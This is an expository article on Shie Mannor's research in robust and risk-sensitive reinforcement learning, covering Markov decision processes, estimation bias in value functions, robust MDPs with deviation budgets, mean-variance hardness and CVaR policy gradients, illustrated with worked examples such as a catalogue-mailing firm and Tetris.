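# Shie Mannor's research on robust and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

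## Shie Mannor, the decision model he uses and his views on deployment

Shie Mannor is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Much of his research concerns what such a program should do when its model of the world is wrong, when it has bad luck, or when its behaviour has to stay within limits. On his laboratory's website, in a page titled *Shie Mannor*, he writes that he took his doctorate at the Technion in 2002, spent two years at MIT with the control theorist John Tsitsiklis, worked at McGill University in Montreal from 2004 to 2010, and has been on the Technion's faculty since 2008. NVIDIA's research profile, *Shie Mannor*, lists papers he wrote with the chip maker's researchers between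 2020 and 2025. The author note to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning Foundations* (2026), by Mannor, Mansour and Tamar, gives his rank at NVIDIA as Distinguished Scientist.

### The Markov decision process

Almost all of this research starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which models sequential decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

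A small example with invented numbers shows the parts of the model. A firm sells by catalogue, and each customer is either active or lapsed. Every month the firm either mails a catalogue or does not. If it mails one to an active customer, it earns $2.80 on average and the customer stays active with probability 0.8. If it does not, it saves the postage and earns $3.30, but the customer stays active with probability only 0.5. A lapsed customer never buys again.

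A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state: "always mail", for instance. The return is the sum of rewards along one run, with later rewards discounted. Here each month's delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. The value function V gives the expected return from each state under a policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

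The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Under "always mail", an active customer's value solves V = 2.80 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V = 2.80 / 0.28 = 10 dollars. Under "never mail", it is 3.30 / 0.55 = 6 dollars. Skipping the catalogue earns more this month but less over the customer's lifetime, and this kind of trade-off is the reason to use an MDP.

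This calculation needs the probabilities. In reinforcement learning the program usually doesn't have them and must learn from runs. Policy gradient methods start from a policy with adjustable parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, say) and move θ in the direction estimated to raise the expected return. Mannor (2019), in *Risk and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, a talk he gave in Princeton, derives the estimate in a few lines. The expected return is a sum over all possible runs x of the run's probability f(x) times its return R(x). Differentiating with respect to θ leaves a sum of ∇f(x) R(x), which is no longer an average over runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by f(x) makes it one again:

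∇E[R] = E[ R(x) ∇log f(x) ]

So the program can run its policy many times and average the quantity in brackets. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient of the logarithm and the program doesn't need them.

A whole run's return is noisy because it depends a lot on luck. Actor-critic learning reduces this noise by training the policy, called the actor, at the same time as a running estimate of the value function, called the critic. The critic scores each step by comparing the outcome with its estimate: r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic estimates that an active customer is worth 10 dollars. After a mailing, a customer who stays active scores 2.80 + 9 − 10 = +1.80, and one who lapses scores 2.80 − 10 = −7.20. Weighted by their probabilities, these scores average to zero. Skipping a mailing averages −2.20, so the actor learns to skip less often.

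### Three ways for the plan to go wrong

All of the above maximises an average under one assumed model. In the Princeton talk Mannor separated three uncertainties that this leaves out.

One problem is error in the parameters. The firm estimated the 0.8 from past customers, and the true value might be 0.75. Mannor's remedy is to choose the policy with the best expected return under the worst parameters considered possible. He traces this idea to robust control, and it leads to the robust MDP.

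The outcome also depends on chance. Even if 0.8 is exactly right, one customer may lapse at once while another buys for years. Mannor illustrates this with two policies, one that wins or loses 1 dollar on a fair coin flip and one that wins or loses 1,000 dollars. Both have an expected return of zero, so the classical objective ranks them equally, though few people would see them as equivalent. To account for this risk, he replaces the expectation with a risk measure, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes.

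The last source of uncertainty is that the model may be the wrong kind. For example, customers may respond to how many catalogues they received last year, which the states "active" and "lapsed" don't record. No value of the transition probability can fix that. Mannor writes the objective as a worst case over possible models, but listing the possible models is much harder than putting a range around a number. What follows is organised around wrong parameters, chance and constraints on behaviour.

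### How estimation error distorts value

Wrong parameters do measurable damage even when data are plentiful. Mannor, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2007) analyzed this in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* for the simplest procedure, which is to count transitions, average rewards and plug the results into the Bellman equation. They distinguish internal variance, which comes from chance in the outcome, from parametric variance, which comes from having estimated the model. A firm with a million customers averages away the internal variance, but the parametric variance remains because every customer's forecast uses the same wrong numbers.

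The Bellman equation is linear in the rewards, so unbiased errors in them add noise but no systematic error. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, so unbiased errors in those can bias the value. In the example above, estimating 0.8 as 0.85 gives a value of 11.91 dollars, and estimating it as 0.75 gives 8.62. The errors are equal and opposite, but the two values average 10.27, above the true 10. The effect grows as γ approaches one because the same error compounds over more periods.

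The real data came from the women's apparel division of a mail-order company and covered 1.72 million customers, 164 million observations and 133 mailings between 1996 and 2002. Mannor and colleagues sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. They split the data at random into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations, estimated a separate model from each, and treated the model from the full data as the truth. Under that model, the average value of the firm's existing policy was 28.54 dollars. The 250 estimates averaged 28.65 dollars, so the bias was trivial. But their standard deviation was 0.97 and their 95 per cent range was 26.59 to 30.49, too wide for an analyst with only one part to tell a policy worth 27 dollars from one worth 30.

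They derived formulas that approximate this spread from a single data set by keeping only the first- and second-order terms in the estimation errors. At a discount factor of 0.98, the true value fell within one predicted standard deviation about 69 per cent of the time and within two about 96 per cent, against targets of 68 and 95. At 0.996 the figures were 63 and 92, because the neglected terms matter more at the higher discount factor.

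Optimising a policy on these estimates makes the problem worse. If two actions both have an average reward of zero, and an optimiser samples each one n times and picks the one that looks better, the estimated value of its choice will be above zero on average. The overestimate is roughly 0.56/√n if the rewards have unit variance. An optimiser makes this kind of choice in every state, so it favours actions whose values are overestimated. In the catalogue data, the researchers optimised policies on 1 per cent of the observations (1.6 million), and the estimated values of these policies exceeded their true values by about 6.3 per cent of the optimal value.

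Evaluating the new policy on data held back from the optimisation removes that inflation, but the chosen policy is still not the best one. With a fifth of the data used for optimisation, the loss was a little under 1 per cent. Mannor and colleagues say they have no solution to this second problem and doubt that a general one exists, because the data do not contain the necessary information.

A loss of 1 per cent is small, and the optimised policy was still predicted to earn about 17 per cent more profit than the firm's own. But this was a very favourable case, with few states, two actions and enormous samples. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), Mannor, Simester and colleagues kept each customer's history whole when they divided the data. If the observations were independent, going from 0.66 million to 16.26 million transactions per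 part should have cut the relative error about fivefold, but it fell only from 6.4 to 2.9 per cent. Plausibly, real customers did not behave quite like the 64-state model, and this mismatch added its own error. The 2007 experiments sampled single observations instead of histories, which made the Markov assumption hold by design.

### "Many algorithms", few successes

When Mannor speaks publicly about his field, he mostly complains that its results don't reach practice. In the 2019 talk, he said that reinforcement learning had many algorithms "but few real-world successes". He also mocked the inference from games to general ability: only clever people play Go well and almost anyone can tell a joke, so computers, which are very good at Go, should find jokes easy.

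Mannor proposed "extended intelligence" as a goal, meaning the design of systems that act as responsible, aware and robust parts of larger systems. He gave it five principles. Awareness means monitoring and reporting the system's own performance and taking account of other agents and people. Accountability means explaining actions in words, by example or in some other interpretable form. Adaptivity means functioning properly under varied conditions, including ones that are hard to predict. Life-cycle consciousness covers debugging, unit tests and interaction with other subsystems. Scalability means that more data and computing power yield a better policy. He concluded that work on risk and robustness serves adaptivity and awareness. That leaves accountability and most of the life cycle outside the mathematics he is best known for.

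The complaint became an essay in January 2023. Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, listed five research practices that they thought were holding the field back:

- Researchers tune methods to particular benchmarks, such as Atari games or simulated robots, and progress on those has no clear relation to practical value.
- They concentrate on sample complexity (how much experience an algorithm needs), when engineering effort, stability and testability often cost more.
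- Theorists study small finite models and pessimistic guarantees that match no real system.
- Comparisons between algorithms also reflect who had more computing power and more skill at tuning.
- Papers almost never report failures, and one impressive demonstration can make an unsolved problem look solved.

They concluded that "at present, RL is uneconomical to deploy". They proposed replacing benchmarks with challenges, which are problems that a group sponsors because a solution would be valuable whatever method produced it. Authors would report measurable progress on the challenge and a "weight class" indicating how much computing power they used. Theory papers would have to address a specific challenge.

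The essay gives Mannor and Tamar's judgement of the field at the time they wrote it. They deliberately left out examples and references to avoid blaming anyone, so readers cannot check how common each fault was. They admit to making some of the mistakes themselves. Their criticism of small finite models applies to much of Mannor's own theory, though the catalogue study is a fair example of what they were asking for, a theoretical question that starts from a firm's actual decision. Mannor appears to have made no public statement on catastrophic AI risk, alignment or AI regulation.

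### What has changed since 2023

Even in 2023 there were exceptions, some of them Mannor's. *Publications* (Mannor, 2019) lists a 2017 paper on a reinforcement learning system that encouraged diabetes patients to exercise. According to NVIDIA's dating, he and his co-authors published their implementation of learned congestion control in the same month as the essay. It regulates traffic in data centres and runs on the company's network cards.

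The large change came from language models, which developers now routinely train with reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the text is the action, and the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly this way, was a month old when the essay appeared. By 2026 a bookseller's blurb for the textbook by Tamar, Mansour and Mannor (2026) presented reinforcement learning as the technology behind ChatGPT. Mannor and Tamar had contrasted their "deployable" approach with a "generalist agent" approach, which trains large agents on diverse problems in the hope that they will be useful later, and had judged the generalist approach to be at an early stage. Language models, the biggest commercial success since then, are closer to the generalist approach.

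Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe two deployments. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, updates its policy by policy gradient, and each cycle from deployment to fresh data takes one and a half to two hours. The tool showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers to riders with an online learner in 2021 and credits it with more than 30 million dollars a year in extra revenue.

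"Uneconomical" is therefore no longer true of the field as a whole. Still, both systems get a lot of feedback, and a bad suggestion or a poor match does little harm. Cursor's objective also covers only a single step, so it mostly leaves out the effect of today's action on tomorrow's state, which is the part of an MDP that makes planning hard. We can't infer much about a power grid from either case.

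The criticism of research practice has held up better. Castro (2025), of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* and supplies the evidence that the 2023 essay left out. On the Atari benchmark, the ranking of two well-known algorithms can change with the choice of games. Scores also depend strongly on whether losing a life ends the episode, a setting that is off by default in two popular software libraries and on in two others. Castro acknowledges that practical uses are growing but says that most, if not all, needed a team of specialists, which is close to the original point about cost. However, he would keep the Atari games and use them to understand why algorithms work, while Mannor and Tamar would rather have researchers solve problems that matter to someone outside the field.

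Other recent work focuses on difficulties that arise after launch. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, identifies two central obstacles: a system often can't gather enough exploratory data on each individual, and the deployment environment changes so much that engineers have to redesign and redeploy. Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that a deployed agent should never stop learning while it still receives a reward signal. This directly challenges any method that prepares a policy in advance for every condition it might meet, as much robust planning does. In their own Lyft case, however, the engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive experiments, switching between the old and new systems, before the full rollout.

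## Robustness to a wrong model

Mannor's remedy for wrong parameters is to plan for the worst ones considered possible, and the robust MDP is the exact form of that idea. It replaces the catalogue firm's single model with a set of possible models, the uncertainty set U, and the goal becomes:

max over policies π of [ min over models P in U of E(return of π under P) ]

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) trace it to the 1970s and list uses in medical decisions, hospital operations and energy systems. They describe the decision maker as averse to ambiguity but neutral towards risk, because only the average return counts within any one model.

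Suppose the firm thinks that a customer's probability of staying active is between 0.75 and 0.85 after a mailing, and knows that it is 0.5 without one. The worst case is 0.75, so always mailing guarantees 8.62 dollars. This is more than the 6 dollars from never mailing, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. If the range extended below about 0.59, mailing would guarantee less than 6 dollars, and a robust firm would stop mailing even though mailing would still be better under its best estimate.

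### Why rectangular sets are solvable and over-cautious

A model contains a probability for every state, action and next state, so finding the worst one looks like an enormous search. Rectangular uncertainty sets break the search into small pieces. In such a set the error in one state places no limit on the error in another, so an imagined opponent, usually called nature, can choose the worst probabilities for each state separately. The minimum then moves inside the Bellman equation:

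V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution.

The equation above lets nature choose separately for each state and action ("sa-rectangular"). The broader "s-rectangular" class allows nature's choices for different actions in the same state to be linked, and the best policy may then have to randomise. Ho and colleagues solve several common kinds of s-rectangular problem, often only a logarithmic factor slower than an ordinary MDP, so computing time is no longer much of an objection to rectangular sets.

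This approach fails when errors in different states are linked. The worst model for one state may be a good model for another, and no state-by-state equation can determine which model is worst overall. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time. For general sets, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method.

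Rectangular uncertainty sets make policies too cautious. Suppose a model has ten independently estimated states, and each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong in the harmful direction. The chance that all ten are badly wrong is about one in ten trillion, yet a policy based on a rectangular set guards against exactly that case. Non-rectangular sets also have support in statistical theory. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), the sets that make the best use of data are often not rectangular, and with large samples they can be ellipsoids, which leave out the corners where all the estimates are badly wrong at once.

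### Lightning Does Not Strike Twice

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed a robust MDP in which at most D states can deviate from the nominal model, which is the best single estimate. The parameters of those states can take any value in their uncertainty sets. The model ranges from an ordinary MDP when D = 0 to the rectangular robust MDP when D equals the number of states.

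In the non-adaptive version, nature picks the deviating states at the start, and the decision maker never learns which they are. This is the natural description of estimation error, but solving it is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is just a line segment between two models. The proof takes a known hard problem, choosing a few points in a network so that every link touches one of them, and rewrites it as a robust MDP. The difficulty comes from uncertain transitions. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

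In the adaptive version the budget counts stages (time steps) instead of states. Nature decides during the run whether to deviate, and after each action the decision maker observes what it did. Suppose an action leads by chance to one of two states, and nature has one deviation. Adaptive nature can wait and strike whichever state comes up, while non-adaptive nature has to commit to one in advance. So nature is more flexible here, but the problem becomes much easier. The current state s and the remaining budget d now contain everything that matters for the future, and backward induction works on the pair:

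v_t(s,d) = max over a of min{ nominal reward + average of v_{t+1}(s′,d), worst deviating reward + average of v_{t+1}(s′,d−1) }

When d = 0, only the nominal term remains. The computing time grows in proportion to D, which is usually affordable.

A three-stage example shows how the recursion works. At each stage, a safe action always yields a reward of 6, while a risky action yields 10, or 0 if nature deviates. Nature can deviate only once. The table gives the guaranteed total and the best action.

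| Stages left | Nature has no deviation left | Nature has one deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (risky) | 6 (safe) |
| 2 | 20 (risky) | 12 (safe) |
| 3 | 30 (risky) | 20 (risky) |

The bottom right entry comes from comparing a risky start with a safe one. After a risky start, nature can deviate, which gives 0 + 20 = 20, or hold back, which gives 10 + 12 = 22. Nature picks the smaller total, so a risky start guarantees 20. A safe start guarantees only 6 + 12 = 18. A fully cautious plan, which allows for a deviation at every stage, chooses the safe action throughout and also guarantees 18.

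Always taking the risky action also guarantees 20, since nature can spoil only one stage. The recursive plan does better only if nature doesn't spoil the first stage. It then switches to the safe action, which guarantees 22, whereas continuing with the risky one still guarantees only 20. But if nature spoils neither stage, the recursive plan earns 22 and always taking the risky action earns 30, so planning for the worst case can reduce reward even when the number of deviations is limited.

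### Choosing the budget

If deviations are independent and stage t deviates with probability α_t, Mannor and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is at most

Σα_t + (1/3) ln(1/δ) [ 1 + √(1 + 18 Σα_t / ln(1/δ)) ]

If each of 100 stages deviates with probability 0.02 and δ = 0.05, then Σα_t = 2 and ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.00. The square root is about 3.61, so the bound is 2 + 1.00 × (1 + 3.61) ≈ 6.6. Since the number of deviations is a whole number, it exceeds 6 with probability at most 5 per cent. The plan can therefore budget for 6 deviations instead of the 100 that a fully cautious plan would allow for.

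The formula is conservative. The chance of more than 6 deviations is about 0.4 per cent by a direct binomial calculation, and a budget of 5 would already meet the 5 per cent target. The assumption that deviations are independent matters more, because neither calculation applies if one recession can disturb twenty months in a row.

They tested the adaptive method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop holds at most 20 items, buys them at 5 and sells them at 50. On a normal day the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, but on some days a rush brings 20 customers. The shop pays a holding cost of 2n² for n items in stock and a penalty of 7n² for n customers it can't serve. They tried three rush probabilities, with 100,000 simulated runs.

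With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as an optimal policy whose model included the rushes. Policies that ignored rushes or expected one every day did worse. This is good evidence that an intermediate budget can help, but the simulation was built to match the theory. Rushes were independent, and the budget was chosen with knowledge of how often they occur. The simulation also shows that good average performance and a strong guarantee require different budgets. In the 100-stage example, the expected number of deviations is 2, but the actual number exceeds 2 about a third of the time.

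### The need to see each deviation

The recursion works only if the decision maker knows how much budget nature has left. Grand-Clément (2026) objects in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a decision maker normally sees only states, not the probabilities that produced them. If a customer lapses, the decision maker can't tell whether the probability of lapsing was still the nominal 20 per cent or had changed. A single observation can prove a change only if the outcome was impossible under the nominal model.

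The 2012 paper anticipated the problem, arguing that some deviations come with an outside signal, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see or a market crash that an investor can see. Others produce outcomes unusual enough to reveal them. In the shop, the probability of 20 or more customers on an ordinary day is only about 0.3 per cent, so the shopkeeper can count each such day as a deviation and allow nature one or two extra deviations.

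That is a fair defence for sudden shocks, but not for the estimation error that motivated the research. If the true retention probability is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the error can't be detected from any single month. It is also present every month, so it would use up the budget almost immediately. Mannor and colleagues also develop an extension that counts a small error as only a fraction of a deviation. This slows the use of the budget but doesn't make the error easier to detect.

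In 2016 Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised the model to k-rectangular uncertainty sets. In such a set, once the decision maker has learned the true parameters of some states, the set of possible parameters for the other states always takes one of at most k forms. An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1, because learning one state's parameters doesn't change what is possible for the rest. A budget of D deviations has k = D + 1, because what is possible for the remaining states depends only on how many deviations are left. The planner adds the current form to the state and solves the larger problem by backward induction. Grand-Clément points out that this again requires the decision maker to observe the parameters, that k can be very large for some simple sets, and that the extension to an infinite horizon is unclear.

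### When the model itself is random

Xu and Mannor's distributionally robust MDP (2010) reduces caution in another way. It treats the transition probabilities as random and assumes that the decision maker knows only a set of possible distributions for them. The firm might be at least 90 per cent sure that the retention probability is 0.75 or more, and certain that it is at least 0.5. An ordinary robust plan would use 0.5, while the distributionally robust plan uses the lowest mean consistent with these beliefs, which is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725.

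Grand-Clément gives four conditions under which such a problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. The distributions must be independent across states, nature must draw new transition probabilities every period, the decision maker must not see the draws, and the set of possible means must be convex and compact (roughly, without gaps or missing edges). Then only the means matter, and they form a rectangular uncertainty set that the usual algorithms can handle. It makes no difference whether nature keeps one distribution throughout or changes it every period.

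To see why, suppose the retention probability is 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance, and nature draws it afresh each month. A customer then stays active with probability 0.8 every month, as if the probability were fixed at 0.8. But if nature draws it once and keeps it, "always mail" is worth 11.15 dollars on average, not 10, for the same reason that unbiased estimation errors can bias a value. The one-time draw better describes a firm that has estimated a fixed number badly, but that problem is intractable in general, even with two possible models. So the reduction makes the 2010 model easy to solve, but it applies when conditions keep changing, not when a single error persists.

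### Limiting the total size of the error

Another approach limits the overall size of the error instead of counting deviations. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which Mannor co-wrote, considers every model within a distance β of the nominal one. The distance is an L_p norm, which is the sum of the absolute errors for p = 1 and ordinary straight-line distance for p = 2. A large error in one state therefore leaves less room for errors elsewhere.

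With p = 2 the set is a ball, and the smallest sa-rectangular set around it is shaped like a cube. In ten dimensions a ball fills 0.25 per cent of the cube around it, and the cube's corners are about three times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that rectangular sets are too cautious. But volume is only a rough guide to how cautious a set is, because a robust policy depends on the single worst model in the set.

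They make the problem manageable by treating the ball as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way nature can divide its total error β among the state-action pairs. Each division gives every pair a fixed allowance b(s,a), which makes the resulting set rectangular. The worst model in the ball is therefore the worst model in one of these sets.

Earlier work had shown that the worst model in such a rectangular set has a simple form, P̂ − bkᵀ, where P̂ is the nominal model. The vector k describes one shift of probability, away from good next states and towards bad ones, and b sets how strongly it applies to each state and action. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change. It lets the researchers write the robust return J_U in terms of quantities from the nominal model:

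J_U = J − γ max over b, k of [ ⟨k,v⟩ ⟨d,b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩) ]

Here J is the nominal return, v the nominal value function and d the discounted number of visits to each state. The brackets ⟨ ⟩ multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results, with b averaged over the policy's actions. v_b is the value function when b replaces the reward. Nature does the most damage by placing errors in states the policy visits often and by pushing the policy towards low-value states, especially those where it will encounter more errors.

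The catalogue firm provides a check. Suppose the error lowers the retention probability from 0.8 to 0.75. An active customer is worth 10 dollars, so the error costs 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 dollars for each month the customer is active. Multiplying by the discounted number of active months, 1/0.28 = 3.57, gives 1.61 dollars. Dividing by the denominator, 1.16, accounts for customers lapsing sooner and so being exposed to the error for less time. The penalty is 1.38 dollars and the robust return is 8.62 dollars, the same return as solving the Bellman equation with a retention probability of 0.75.

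To find the largest penalty, the algorithm repeatedly guesses a value, tests whether it is too high or too low, and halves the range left to search. In experiments with p = 2 and eight actions, Kumar and colleagues gave four methods equal computing time. Their method found much larger penalties than random sampling, which means it came closer to the true worst case. A general-purpose optimiser applied to the same formula did slightly better on average, although it sometimes got stuck at a poor answer.

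If another method finds a larger penalty, the new algorithm has missed the worst model. Each halving step requires solving a smaller maximisation problem, which the paper solves only approximately for p = 2. The error is unsafe because a penalty that is too small makes the guaranteed return look too high.

The radius β must also be small enough that every model in the set has valid probabilities. Read literally, this condition rules out any positive radius if some transition is impossible in the nominal model, since a small error could make that transition's probability negative. The catalogue firm breaks the condition because its lapsed customers never return. Ho and colleagues raise a related objection to a 2021 method by Derman, Geist and Mannor, which turns rectangular robustness into penalties added to an ordinary MDP. The method is almost as fast as non-robust planning, but its worst-case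 probabilities can be negative or fail to add up to one, and the uncertainty set has to shrink as the number of states grows.

The main experiments also evaluate only given policies. The paper offers a policy gradient method for finding a good policy, but its bound on the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the allowed error. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 100 million iterations times a constant.

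### What the complexity results imply

Kumar and colleagues argue that the known NP-hardness proof does not apply to their sets. The proof requires many separate constraints on the model, and an L_p ball has only one. Ruling out this proof doesn't show that the problem is easy. Grand-Clément proves NP-hardness for another set that looks very simple, in which every state shares one unknown list of transition probabilities.

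The first version of the paper also claimed the first policy evaluation algorithms for non-rectangular sets. That was too strong, since *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* had presented a complete solution scheme in 2023. The conference version, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), claims only the first polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for the L₁ case.

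Three papers from 2026 make this narrower claim look sensible, although they cover only rectangular sets. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* shows that evaluating a fixed deterministic policy takes polynomial time when linear constraints define the set, as they do for L₁. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues) gives an efficient exact method for the L_∞ norm, which limits the largest single error. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues) extends this to L₁ for a fixed discount factor.

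For p = 2, however, the same paper shows that even with rectangular sets, deciding exactly whether the value exceeds a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. That problem was posed in 1976 and still has no known polynomial-time solution. The result is consistent with the 2025 algorithm, which only approximates the value. But the polynomial-time claim is for p = 1, while the experiments used p = 2.

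### Large problems and altered actions

All of these methods store a value for each state, which is impossible when there are billions of states. In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs Using Function Approximation* (2014), Tamar, Mannor and Xu instead approximated the value function by a weighted sum of a few features, and projected the result of each robust Bellman update back onto those features. They tested the method on pricing financial options. Their convergence guarantee requires every model in the uncertainty set to keep each transition's probability below 1/γ times its probability in the process that generates the data, or about 1.11 times at γ = 0.9. Even the catalogue firm's modest range fails this test, because it raises the chance of lapsing from 0.20 to 0.25, a ratio of 1.25.

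*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, uses an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions, which avoids the need to specify a set of transition models. In one version, the adversary has probability α of replacing the chosen action with its own. In the other, it adds a disturbance to a continuous action, such as the force a robot's motor applies. If an adversary cancelled the firm's mailings with probability 0.1, "always mail" would be worth 9.28 dollars instead of 10.

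The designer then has to choose only one number, α, and the method works with neural networks. In simulated robot tasks it produced more robust policies and often improved performance even without disturbances. The protection is narrower, however, because the adversary can only cause effects that some available action could cause. The policy has no guarantee against other changes in the environment.

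## Sensitivity to the risk of bad outcomes

More data can correct a wrong model, but the 1,000-dollar coin flip from Mannor's Princeton talk would remain just as risky. A decision maker who prefers the 1-dollar flip needs an objective that depends on more than the mean.

### Penalising variance

One such objective is the mean-variance objective, which Harry Markowitz proposed for investment portfolios in 1952. It maximises E[R] − β Var[R], where R is the return and β sets how much the decision maker dislikes variability. Another version maximises the mean while keeping the variance below a limit. The two bets have variances of 1 and 1,000,000, so any positive β favours the smaller bet.

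This small change to the objective makes planning much harder. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) considered problems with a fixed number of steps and asked whether some policy has a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v. The question is NP-hard when the policy may use the reward accumulated so far, or the whole history. When the policy sees only the time and the current state, the question is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even if all the numbers involved are small. Both results hold with or without randomised actions.

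The proof of the first result uses a process that ends at once with a reward of zero with probability one half. Otherwise, it passes through n states, and in state i the policy chooses whether to gain or lose a given amount r_i. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting the list of amounts into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every long list of large numbers.

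The problem is easier when the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, because the planner can add the accumulated reward to the state and use linear programming to check whether a policy achieves exactly a given mean with a variance below the limit. For a mean of "at least λ", Mannor and Tsitsiklis found only an approximation, which can miss both targets by small amounts that the user chooses. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the fixed-horizon problem as lacking an efficient approach. In his talk, Mannor said that "most risk related problems are (really) hard" and advised giving up on exact solutions for all but the simplest.

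Variance also penalises good luck, a flaw that faster computers can't fix. Suppose a first step pays 0 or 1 dollar with equal chance, and the policy may then collect another dollar or decline it. A policy that collects only after an initial 0 always ends with 1 dollar and has zero variance. Always collecting gives 1 or 2 dollars, which is never worse, yet a strict variance limit rules it out. Mannor and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that the decision maker may deliberately seek losses after an unexpectedly good start.

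### Conditional value at risk and its gradient

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α avoids this because it averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. The return at the edge of that fraction is the α-quantile, q. Suppose a policy returns 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its mean is 8.5, but the worst fifth of its outcomes is half 0s and half 5s, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.5.

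A policy gradient method for CVaR seems easy to build: run the policy many times, keep the worst fraction α of runs, and average the usual gradient over those. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed that this is wrong. Write f(z) for the probability density of the return, which depends on the policy's parameters θ. Then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, with the integral running from −∞ to q

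Changing θ alters the density, but it also moves the edge q. The derivative therefore has two terms:

∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q ]

The naive method leaves out the second term. To remove the unknown ∇q, Tamar and colleagues use the fact that the tail always contains probability α, so that its derivative is zero:

0 = ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q

Substituting this into the previous line gives

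∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz = E[ (R − q) ∇log f(R) | R ≤ q ]

The correction subtracts the quantile from each return. Ordinary policy gradient can subtract any constant, because ∇log f averages to zero over all runs. That average is not zero over the worst runs alone, so here the constant must be the quantile.

Leaving it out can cause a large error. If the return is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, raising θ by one raises the CVaR by one, so the true gradient is 1. At α = 0.5 the naive estimate is about 1 + 0.80θ. When θ = −2 the estimate is −0.6, so the program would make its returns worse.

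In practice the program sorts its N runs by return, takes the return ranked αN from the bottom as its estimate of the quantile q, and averages over the runs below it. The program replaces f(R) with the probability of the whole run, so the transition probabilities drop out as they did before. Estimating the quantile introduces a bias that shrinks like 1/√N. With slowly growing batches, the method converges to a local optimum.

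### The Tetris test

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris with scoring that rewarded risk-taking. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could take many small rewards or build up the board and wait for a large one. Games lasted at most 1,000 steps. Both methods started from the same partly trained policy, and the risk-sensitive method maximised CVaR at α = 0.05 using 1,000 games per update. The scores come from Mannor's talk.

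| Method | Average score | CVaR of the score (worst 5 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy gradient | 451 | 323 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 414 | 394 |

The CVaR policy's average score was 8 per cent lower than the other policy's, but its score in the worst games was 22 per cent higher. It also avoided creating deep wells, which are narrow gaps that score well when the right piece arrives but raise the stack until it does.

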